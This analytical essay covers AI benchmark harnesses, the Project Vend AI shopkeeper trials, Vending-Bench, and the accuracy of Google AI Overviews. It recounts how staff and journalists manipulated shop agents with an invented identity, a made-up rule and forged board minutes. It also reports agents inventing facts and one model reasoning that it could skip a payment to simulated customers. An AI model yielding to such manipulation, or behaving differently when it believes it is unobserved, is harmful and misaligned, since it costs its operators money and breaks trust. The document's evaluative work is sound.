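Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW had printed the comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

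One might try to divide the invalid comparison into a part due to the model and a part due to the harness:

$$99.9 - 7.8 = (62.7 - 7.8) + (99.9 - 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2$$

On this calculation, the new model accounts for about 60% of the gain. But the split depends on which change comes first, because the harness helps the two models by different amounts. If Sol would score about 22% with both settings on, as in the rough estimate above, changing the harness first adds about 15 points and then changing the model adds about 77, so the new model accounts for 84% of the gain.

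The comparison between 62.7% and 7.8% also assumes that the Standard harness stayed the same between July and September. In April, according to the prompt, the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. In July, OpenAI described a record of past moves with brief notes. In September, ARC Prize described notes that a model chooses to keep. All three descriptions could fit the same software, and TNW assumes they do. However, ARC Prize's September article does not mention the 175,000-character limit, and its harness documentation, *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, covers the format of replies but not how the harness handles history.

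These descriptions leave open the possibility that the harness changed in a way that could account for part of the increase. The code is open source, so comparing the July and September versions would show whether anything relevant changed, and rerunning Sol in the September version would show how much it mattered. But a large improvement could have occurred without a change in the harness, since Opus 5 had already scored almost four times as much as Sol under the July conditions.

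The harness explains only part of Sol's 7.8% score. Astra also lost its private reasoning after every move, but it still did well on many of the games and scored 62.7%. Sol was therefore weak at playing from notes, in addition to having the handicap that OpenAI found.

### A common interface or the provider's own

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives models from different companies the same conditions. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness, deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI recommends comparing models with retained reasoning and compaction turned on, because those settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex.

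The same interface can handicap some models more than others. A harness that preserves only visible text does more harm to a model trained to plan in private than to one that writes its plans out. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Claude's API already offered. If it had, the July leaderboard partly reflected differences between the APIs.

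The human testers, whose results set the baseline, remembered their thinking from one move to the next, so in this respect the Provider Adapter harness is closer to the human test than the Standard one. The testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so ARC Prize regards scores from a harness with those tools as the joint performance of the model and the tools.

The provider's own settings are harder to inspect because, in the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's systems store Astra's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read. A company could add features that help with this particular kind of game, and the score would again measure preparation. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI's July experiment with a rule that addresses this risk. The Decoder reports that he accepts general API settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3,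 but rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

OpenAI's two settings pass this test. Live Science calls the Provider Adapter harness proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. The two accounts are compatible if Live Science means that a rival cannot use OpenAI's stored reasoning with its own model. The rival can still offer an equivalent feature, and ARC Prize's policy defines the harness by the context management the provider has designed.

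ARC Prize now reports both scores with separate labels. Someone comparing Astra with Sol should use the Standard scores, while someone who wants to know the most that Astra can do should use the Provider Adapter scores. For a product such as the furniture shop's assistant, the more relevant score depends on the shop's own software. If the shop connects to OpenAI through the older Chat Completions API and does not preserve the model's reasoning, its customers may be getting performance closer to Astra's in the Standard harness.

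This result does not show that harnesses generally matter this much. In the pooled regression described earlier, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Retaining earlier reasoning helps on ARC-AGI-3 because each game is long and a player succeeds by remembering what it has found out. It could not raise the score on a test made up of single questions, where there is no earlier reasoning to retain.

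### Near-perfect scores from custom harnesses

Other developers have claimed scores close to 100% with their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level in the harness from the developer's open-source toolkit for building agents. TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level in a harness from Nvidia. Opus 5's official score is 30.2%.

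The Strands Agents post does not mention any verification by ARC Prize, so the score should count as unconfirmed. The score covers 25 games, the same number as the public set. *Schema* (2026), a paper on another harness for the benchmark, reports that the public set has 183 levels. Anyone could have studied the public games for months. ARC Prize does not verify entries on its community leaderboard by default. When it verifies an ARC-AGI-3 score, it runs the system on the semi-private games and accepts the result only if it is within 15 points of the public score.

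Strands Agents describes its harness as the same minimal one that developers use in their products, but its published code builds on PRO-LONG, a harness from a team that had helped ARC Prize test the benchmark before its launch. The harness saves every board to a file. Opus 5 could search those files and write programs to analyse them, and it wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. This analysis did not lower the score, which counts only moves in the game.

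If the result is genuine, Opus 5 can solve these games with a searchable history and a programming tool, which would be a real capability. It would not show that Opus 5 is as capable as Astra, which had neither tool in the Provider Adapter harness. According to Strands Agents, the PRO-LONG research found that its approach scored about as well as two more specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler, while using a sixth to a quarter of the tokens. This suggests that a system needs some way to consult its history, and that the particular method affects token use more than the score.

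A high score can also overstate how general an ability is, even in the official harness. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says these results are consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his benchmark cannot show what data Anthropic used.

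## Project Vend: an AI shopkeeper, better tools and hostile customers

ARC Prize could compare two harnesses fairly because Astra played the same games in both. Conditions in a real shop are harder to keep constant. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Over the following months they changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and the customers changed their behaviour too.

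### Phase one: Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout, and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs to have the shelves restocked, and it ordered from wholesalers without knowing that they were also Andon Labs.

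The customers were Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic says they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions, but employees persuaded it to offer discount codes, lower existing quotes, and give away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where about 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

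Claudius also made mistakes when customers were not hostile. Someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. One afternoon in spring 2025, it invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this.

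The largest single loss is harder to classify. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. According to Anthropic's June report, it quoted prices without doing any research, which sounds like a problem that better tools and instructions could fix. According to the December report on phase two, mischievous employees goaded it into selling at a loss, which sounds like a problem with the customers. Both accounts may be accurate, but they suggest different remedies and different predictions about a shop with ordinary customers.

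In June, Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. It expected better prompts and tools, along with more capable models, to fix or reduce many of the failures.

### Phase two: new models, tools and colleagues

The December report, also called Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes these changes:

- Claude Sonnet 4.0 replaced 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced 4.0.
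- A customer-records system kept track of customers, suppliers and orders.
- The stock list always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item.
- A web browser let it check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites.
- Payment links let it collect money before it ordered anything.
- New instructions required it to check the price and delivery time of any newly requested product before replying.
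- A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive (CEO), set sales targets, and ruled on financial requests.
- A third agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other merchandise.

Anthropic also opened shops in New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. When customers acted in good faith, Claudius now found goods reliably, set prices that left a margin, and completed its sales. Other customers could still easily fool it. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract that fixed the January price of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, an employee claimed without evidence to have the support of a whole department, and Claudius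 ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected CEO.

Cash's record as CEO is mixed. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it. An evaluator who counted only discounts would have judged Cash a success. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of the CEO.

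Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes. This is plausible, since the checks addressed Claudius's habit of quoting prices without research. But nobody ran the shop with the checks and without the other changes. Eight changes that are each present or absent allow $2^8 = 256$ versions of the shop, and Project Vend tried only a few of them. Anthropic's chart marks when Claudius got the customer records and when new machines opened, but Anthropic also warns that there was no clean break between the phases. A before-and-after comparison would be convincing only if each change had been followed by a long period without other changes, and customers had behaved the same throughout.

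Anthropic reports that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because customers had stopped asking for them.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

Anthropic wanted new opponents for its AI shopkeeper, so in mid-November 2025 it offered the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*. In an account republished by To Vima, the newspaper's columnist Joanna Stern describes a cabinet with a fridge and a touch screen but no locks or sensors. Customers paid on trust, and Stern stocked the shelves and recorded their contents by hand.

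The newsroom began with the phase-one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. While only a handful of colleagues could write to it, Claudius followed its rules strictly. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours persuading Claudius, in an exchange of more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then declared a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's head of data journalism, later made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom returned the PlayStation, so the final loss was probably smaller.

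After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as CEO. This version rejected price cuts and special orders for a while. Long came back with a forged PDF describing the business as a public-benefit corporation, set up partly to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff. She added fake board minutes that suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them, and made everything free again.

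*Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* (Wilkins) presented the shopkeeper as Anthropic's most advanced model, and its full headline mentions the PlayStation and the fish. According to Stern, the shop made both purchases and lost more than $1,000 in the first week, when it ran on a model that Anthropic had already replaced twice in its own office. The coverage was right that a newer model also failed, since Sonnet 4.5 gave the stock away too, but Stern reports no separate loss for it.

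Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's stress-testing team, told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the one Claude's users get. He did not say which were missing, so outsiders cannot tell how much they would have helped. The effect of safeguards varied widely in tests of another type of attack, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the success rate of such attacks from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt when the model used a browser, but only from 7.1% to 5.1% when it operated a computer's screen directly. Neither test involved forged board minutes, which a filter for hidden commands might well let through.

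The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page lists the newsroom trial as an incident in which an AI agent reportedly caused financial losses. The losses were real, but Anthropic had set up the trial to see how the agents would fail, and it praised the journalists for their skill at making them fail. The trial is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often such agents would fail in an ordinary office.

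### Did a full context window cause the collapse?

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. As messages accumulate, the original instructions make up a smaller share of that text, and the model may stop following them.

This fits the order of events, since Claudius kept to its rules at first and gave way as the conversation grew. But the number of people trying to trick it grew at the same time. Suppose that each message from Long had a 2% chance of success, however long the history was, and that she wrote 70 of the 140. The chance that at least one would work is

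$$1 - 0.98^{70} \approx 76\%$$

The 70th message was no more likely to work than the first, but an onlooker would still have the impression that the agent's resistance was wearing down. The attacks also improved. Forged board minutes might have persuaded an agent that had just started work.

Earlier research also gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In *Vending-Bench*, a simulation of the same business, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found no clear correlation between an agent's failures and the point at which its context window filled. Both work at Andon Labs, so the company already had evidence against a simple version of the explanation. That evidence is limited because the simulated agents used other models, mostly saw only the last 30,000 tokens, and never dealt with a group of journalists. A direct test would present the forged PDF to several fresh copies of Claudius and to several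 others after weeks of harmless conversation. If both groups accepted it equally often, the length of the history would not explain the failure.

### How the share of hostile requests changes the result

Let $a$ be the share of requests that come from people trying to make the agent fail, $f_o$ its failure rate on ordinary requests, and $f_h$ its failure rate on hostile ones. Its overall failure rate is

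$$F = (1 - a)\,f_o + a\,f_h$$

Anthropic and the *Journal* published none of these three numbers, so the ones below are invented.

| Setting | Hostile share $a$ | Ordinary failures $f_o$ | Hostile failures $f_h$ | Overall $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office while tricking the agent is a novelty | 20% | 2% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Same office after the novelty has worn off | 5% | 2% | 40% | 3.9% |
| Bored office, with better tools | 5% | 1% | 40% | 3.0% |
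| Newsroom | 60% | 2% | 40% | 24.8% |
| Newsroom, with better tools | 60% | 1% | 40% | 24.4% |

The same system fails on about 4% of requests in the bored office and 25% in the newsroom. The office's failure rate falls by more than half when its staff lose interest, even though the agent hasn't improved. Better tools that halve the ordinary failure rate reduce the overall rate by a quarter in the bored office but barely change it in the newsroom. With numbers like these, observers could correctly judge phase two a success in the office and a failure at the newspaper.

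The hostile share counts requests rather than people, so one persistent customer can raise it a lot. The formula also counts all failures equally. Suppose an ordinary failure costs the shop $1 and a hostile one costs $20. In the bored office, 1,000 requests would then lead to 19 ordinary failures, costing $19 in total, and 20 hostile ones, costing $400 in total, so hostile customers would cause about half of the failures but 95% of the loss.

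More seriously, the formula treats requests as separate. After Barry got the prices cut to zero, everyone got their drinks free, including customers who had never tried to trick anyone. One successful attack can push the ordinary failure rate close to 100% until somebody notices. An evaluator who measures $f_o$ in a shop with only cooperative customers and then applies it to a newsroom will therefore expect too few failures.

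### Separating model, tools and customers

A factorial design, which tests every combination of model, tools and customer type, could separate the causes. With two versions of each factor, there are eight conditions. The failure rates in this table are again invented.

| Model | Tools and checks | Cooperative customers | Hostile customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Phase one | 12% | 60% |
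| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Phase two | 5% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Phase one | 8% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Phase two | 2% | 40% |

With cooperative customers, the new tools alone reduce failures from 12% to 5%, while the new model alone reduces them only to 8%. With hostile customers, the new model helps more than the new tools. A buyer who expects honest customers would therefore buy the new tools first, and one who expects fraud would buy the new model first. Project Vend's published results correspond roughly to the top and bottom rows, so they can't support either decision.

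Because a single trick can affect every later sale, the experiment should randomise whole shops rather than individual requests. Five fresh shops in each of the eight conditions would make 40, and each comparison could use all of them. For instance, the evaluator would estimate the effect of the model by comparing 20 shops with the old model and 20 with the new. It is harder to find out whether tools help more with one type of customer than the other, because the uncertainty in that estimate is twice as large. Adding the CEO as a fourth factor would double the number of conditions.

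A study comparing versions would need to control the customers as carefully as the software. The journalists in the newsroom practised on the old version for a week before testing the new one, which made the second test harder. Randomly assigning people to versions would avoid this. Scripted customers never get bored or learn, but they also can't switch to a new tactic, such as inventing a board meeting, when their first one fails. A thorough study would therefore use both scripts and people.

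Even the ordinary customers in these trials were unusual. Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). People who work there presumably know better than most how to mislead a language model, and have more reason to try it for fun.

### Vending-Bench, the simulated version

A simulation is much cheaper to repeat than an office shop. In the original Vending-Bench, from February 2025, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to keep its vending machine, and has up to 2,000 messages to make money. A language model writes the wholesalers' emails, but equations simulate the customers, who never speak to the agent and so can't talk it into a discount. Each product has a reference price, a base level of sales, and an elasticity that determines how strongly sales react to price. With an elasticity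 of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer.

The agents still broke down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final $2,218 over five runs, but one run ended at $476. In its shortest run, it tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, decided that the business had failed, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee kept being charged. This is strong evidence that mischievous customers did not cause all the failures of early AI shopkeepers.

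Vending-Bench 2 extends the task to a full simulated year and, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains, adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Anthropic's system card gives these balances for two consecutive models:

| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

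Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, even though it did better on nearly all of Anthropic's other capability tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the newer model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left the vending machine mostly empty.

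Opus 4.7 did better with more reasoning effort, but Opus 4.8 did worse. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high effort, and the software had to summarise its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that important details got lost in the summaries. The number of summaries gives new support to a more specific form of the context-window explanation, though only a run with the same effort and a larger window would confirm it. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the pattern did not recur with Claude Fable 5, which did worse than Opus 4.7 at every effort level and gained little from a lower one.

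The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July 2026, its average when working alone. In a competition where several agents sell at the same location and can email each other, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) confuses the two tests, describing the $11,182 as the result of a year of competition.

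Whether $11,182 is a good result depends on which human performance it is compared with. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, and Opus 5's result is 18% of that. But in the original benchmark, one person with no prior knowledge of the task tried it for five hours and finished with $844, well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average.

Futurism compared the newsroom trial with a later simulation and took Claude Opus 4.6's success there as a sign of major improvement. Opus 4.6 may well have been a better shopkeeper, but it did not have to deal with journalists in the simulation. The agents also often recognise that they are in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, so it might have paid real customers.

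Newer simulations still find weaknesses in how agents run an ordinary business. *AutoVend* (2026) put a single agent in charge of 20 machines that shared a warehouse, so it had to get the right stock to each location before it could sell anything. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based stock-control program. That comparison is useful because a company could install such a program instead of an agent.

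### Is resisting manipulation part of the job?

One could object that separating hostile from ordinary customers judges Claudius too leniently. Real shops deal with fraud, and an owner would soon dismiss an employee who gave away stock to customers with forged memos. On this view, the newsroom was a fair test of a skill that shopkeepers need and that the office had tested too gently.

The objection is right for anyone deciding whether to install such an agent, because the job includes saying no and the agents often failed to do so. Anthropic traces many of their problems to training that makes models helpful, so they did business like a friend who wants to be nice. Knowing the cause does not reduce the shop's losses.

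The Vending-Bench results also suggest that resisting swindlers is a separate skill, which a model can lose while it improves at other things. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 with a component that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, but omitted it from Opus 4.8's training because it had contributed to misbehaviour. A post collected on Backlist connects this omission with the newer model's poor results. The comparison suggests that training can change how a model handles a swindler, but because the component covered both subjects, it can't show how much of the decline came from weaker resistance and how much from weaker business sense.

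Resistance to one kind of manipulation also does not guarantee resistance to another. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, when the models operated a computer's screen, hidden instructions succeeded in 7.1% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 4.7. When the models used a browser, the rates were 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 40.0% for Opus 4.7. The browser comparison somewhat favours Opus 4.8, because the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

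The objection goes too far if it means that a shopkeeper must withstand every level of hostility. Long could forge board minutes without risking her job or arrest, and she could try as often as she liked. Most customers of a real shop have neither her freedom nor her patience. A determined opponent can also find weaknesses in very strong systems, as people did with a Go program that normally beats the best human players. The newsroom results therefore support the claim that these two versions of Claudius could not withstand skilled, persistent deception, but they are much weaker evidence about whether either version could have sold snacks to ordinary customers.

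A shop can also set limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. If the checkout software blocked any price below cost without a manager's approval, Barry's invented rule could not have made the drinks free, even if Claudius accepted it. The furniture shop's rule that a person must approve refunds above €100 is a similar limit. Such limits make the system more robust without making the model harder to fool, so testing the agent without them would underestimate the shop's robustness.

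Nobody tried the same tricks on a person, so whether a person would have done better is unknown. In the original Vending-Bench, a person worked through the same text interface as the models. A comparable newsroom test would have a newly hired shopkeeper use the Slack account, without seeing the office and with only the information Claudius had, and let the 70 journalists try again.

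## Google's AI Overviews: what widely shared failures show

On 14 May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes and Google places above its ordinary search results. Anyone in the United States with a search box could look for bad answers, whereas only about 70 journalists could write to the *Journal*'s AI shopkeeper. The public saw mainly the worst answers. According to Quartz, users were sharing strange ones about a week after the launch. The best-known recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* also lists a suggestion to put petrol in spaghetti and a claim that only 17 American presidents had been white.

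These answers look like proof that language models lack common sense. But the model was only one part of the system that produced them.

### How the rocks answer came about

On 30 May, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, published a blog post, *AI Overviews*, explaining the errors. Unlike a chatbot, which can answer from its training data alone, an overview starts with a search. Google's ranking software finds pages that match the query, and a customised language model writes a summary that those pages should support, with links to them. Google therefore expected few invented facts. It attributed most errors to misread queries, misread language on web pages, or a shortage of good pages.

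For example, when someone searched "How many rocks should I eat?", AI Overviews presented a joke as dietary advice. Hardly any serious pages discuss that question, and Google calls such a gap a data void. However, a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject from *The Onion*. The search found that page, and the model summarised it faithfully.

The glue came from a discussion forum, where people post sincere tips and jokes side by side.

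### Which of Google's explanations others could check

Outsiders could confirm that some of the errors came from jokes. A journalist at Platformer reproduced the answer about rocks and traced it to *The Onion*. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some other answers came from decade-old spoof comments.

They could also check that the question was rare by using Google Trends, a public tool that shows how often people search for a phrase. Rarity explains why there were few good pages, but it doesn't excuse the answer, because the software could have shown no overview. One of Google's fixes was to detect nonsensical queries and not show overviews for them.

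Google also said that some new searches were "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". That is plausible, but outsiders couldn't tell who had typed an odd query or why. A parent whose toddler has swallowed a pebble might type something similar to the rocks question.

Platformer partly confirms the claim about forged screenshots, agreeing that many of the most viral ones were fake. Google went further and said that certain dangerous answers, including some about depression, had never appeared. One of these seems to be an answer telling a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, which Quartz had reported as genuine. Only Google had the records to settle whether these answers had appeared.

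Google suggested that people run the search themselves. If the answer appears again, it is real, but if it doesn't, that proves little, because Google was changing the system during those weeks and overviews vary from one run to the next. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that two simultaneous runs of the same search shared an average of 66% of their overview sources, compared with 78% for ordinary results.

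### Retrieval errors and model errors

Several features of AI Overviews can cause errors that the same model might not make in a chat window. A free search page has to respond quickly and cheaply, which favours a small model that does little reasoning. Grossman and colleagues describe the model behind overviews as a lightweight version of Gemini, Google's family of models. The model also has to write from the pages it receives, even if they are jokes. Because overviews appear by default, the software must also decide which questions to answer. An ordinary list of links that includes *The Onion* contains no error and shows readers where the article comes from, whereas a summary removes that clue.

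The 2024 model might well have advised against eating rocks if asked directly, since there is far more ordinary writing about food than satire about rocks. This is a guess, but an evaluator with access to the model could test it by taking the questions that overviews got wrong and changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the system | Likely cause if the error disappears |
|---|---|
| Same model, no web pages | The retrieved pages misled the model |
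| Same model, pages that a person has chosen | The search selected poor pages |
| Same model and pages, more reasoning | Google's savings on time and cost |
| Frontier model, same pages | The limits of the smaller model |

Each condition needs several runs, and the evaluator should include questions that overviews got right as well, to see what each change breaks.

Outsiders can only approximate this test. Google uses a customised model, and Oumi, an AI start-up that has measured the accuracy of overviews, points out that nobody outside Google knows exactly what text the model receives. Grossman and colleagues came fairly close in December 2025, when they sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a similar lightweight model, with web search on and extended reasoning off. The overviews and Gemini shared only 11% of their sources. On debate questions, such as whether to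 restrict meat consumption, 33.4% of overviews opened with a yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Similar models evidently behave differently in different products, but the study did not measure accuracy.

Two figures also suggest that retrieval helps overall. Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Gemini 3 gave false information 28% of the time without Search in Google's internal tests. Oumi found that about 9% of overviews were wrong with Gemini 3. The two tests may have used different questions and graders, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure how much retrieval adds.

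Even a controlled comparison of the two totals would hide something. Suppose the model alone gets 280 of 1,000 questions wrong, and retrieval reduces this to 90. Retrieval might have corrected 190 answers and spoiled none. Or it might have corrected 240 and spoiled 50:

$$280 - 240 + 50 = 90$$

In the second case, retrieval would cause more than half of the remaining errors but still make the product much better. Telling the two cases apart requires both answers to every question.

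Google limited satire and user-generated content in AI Overviews in 2024, but the problem persisted. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua hours before it took place, and the overview named Paul. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account named him as the winner.

### Why shared failures give no failure rate

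Let $N$ be the number of overviews that people saw in a given period, $e$ the share that were wrong, and $s$ the chance that someone publicly shared a wrong one. The number of shared failures is then

$$S = N \times e \times s$$

The public can count $S$ but wants to know $e$. Suppose 300 different wrong answers circulate, all of them genuine. Those 300 answers are consistent with very different error rates, depending on the values invented for the two unknowns.

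| Overviews seen ($N$) | Chance that a wrong one is shared ($s$) | Error rate ($e$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 30% |

If half of the 300 were forged, each rate would halve, a small correction compared with the thousandfold range. People who hunt for bad answers add another distortion, as the hostile customers did in Project Vend, because their queries raise $e$ above its value for ordinary searches.

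People are also more likely to share some kinds of error than others. They share advice to eat rocks because it is funny, but a wrong tax deadline is dull, and the reader may not even notice it. If Google had fixed only the funny errors, the screenshots would have stopped, but the error rate would have barely changed.

Google said in its blog post that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. This rate covers harmful or obscene content, not wrong answers, and it counts each query once, however many people typed it.

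Critics have also used questionable denominators. Sims multiplies an error rate of about one in ten by 5 trillion Google searches a year to get more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an overview. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on 51.5% of a set of real users' queries, which would reduce the estimate to about 29 million. Even that assumes people's everyday searches are as hard as the test questions used to measure the error rate.

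### Accuracy measurements in 2025 and 2026

There is now much better evidence than a collection of screenshots. Oumi tested overviews for the *New York Times* with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used searches trending on Google. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. The numbers in the last column measure different things.

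| Test | Date | Questions | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | October 2025 | SimpleQA | Gemini 2 | 85% of overviews correct |
| Oumi | February 2026 | SimpleQA | Gemini 3 | 91% of overviews correct |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 showed an overview | Customised Gemini | Cited pages supported 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 16–18 September 2026 | 3,611 health questions | Gemini | 38.2% of available points |

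The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi's sample contained 4,326 searches. An AI model compared each overview with the known answer. The improvement in accuracy from 85% to 91% coincided with the change of model, but Google could also have changed its search software in those months.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected set with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about three points of each other, so the wrong answers probably have little effect on the results. Commenters on the *Times* article asked how one AI could reliably grade another. Oumi had checked a small sample of the AI judgements by hand, and comparing a short answer with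 a known correct one is fairly easy.

Oumi's reply does not address the objection that the questions are unrepresentative. Hard questions tend to make the product look worse than it is in everyday use. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no overview appeared, so its sample may include answers that most users would never see.

Oumi's most alarming figure is that only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources. An overview failed if it contained a single unsupported claim, even if that claim was true. Oumi compared each claim only with the passage that Google linked to, though the model may have read more of the page. Oumi also develops and promotes the software it used to make these judgements.

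Xu and colleagues used searches people were actually making, though half of them were about sports. Of the 98,020 claims they extracted from the overviews, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of all the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The study's software did not read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the share without support would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also counted as unsupported only because the cited page had changed by the time the software read it.

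An answer can accurately reflect its source and still be false. Google's 2024 answer about eating rocks summarised its source correctly, so it would have passed a test of whether the source supports the answer.

Agnoli and colleagues measured the quality of the answers more directly. Most of the points that overviews lost for accuracy were for missing content, so the 38.2% figure doesn't mean that 62% of the advice was wrong. Physicians had written the criteria for chatbots, whose answers are somewhat longer, and the questions averaged 44 words, far more than a typical search. On questions about emergencies, 94.9% of overviews directed people to care with suitable urgency. A more worrying result is that 22.2% of overviews contained a specific false or harmful claim, according to the AI grader, on the 2,065 questions for which physicians had named such a claim to avoid.

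An earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues' summary, the vast majority of overviews left out basic medical safeguards. Such omissions matter to patients but would hardly ever go viral.

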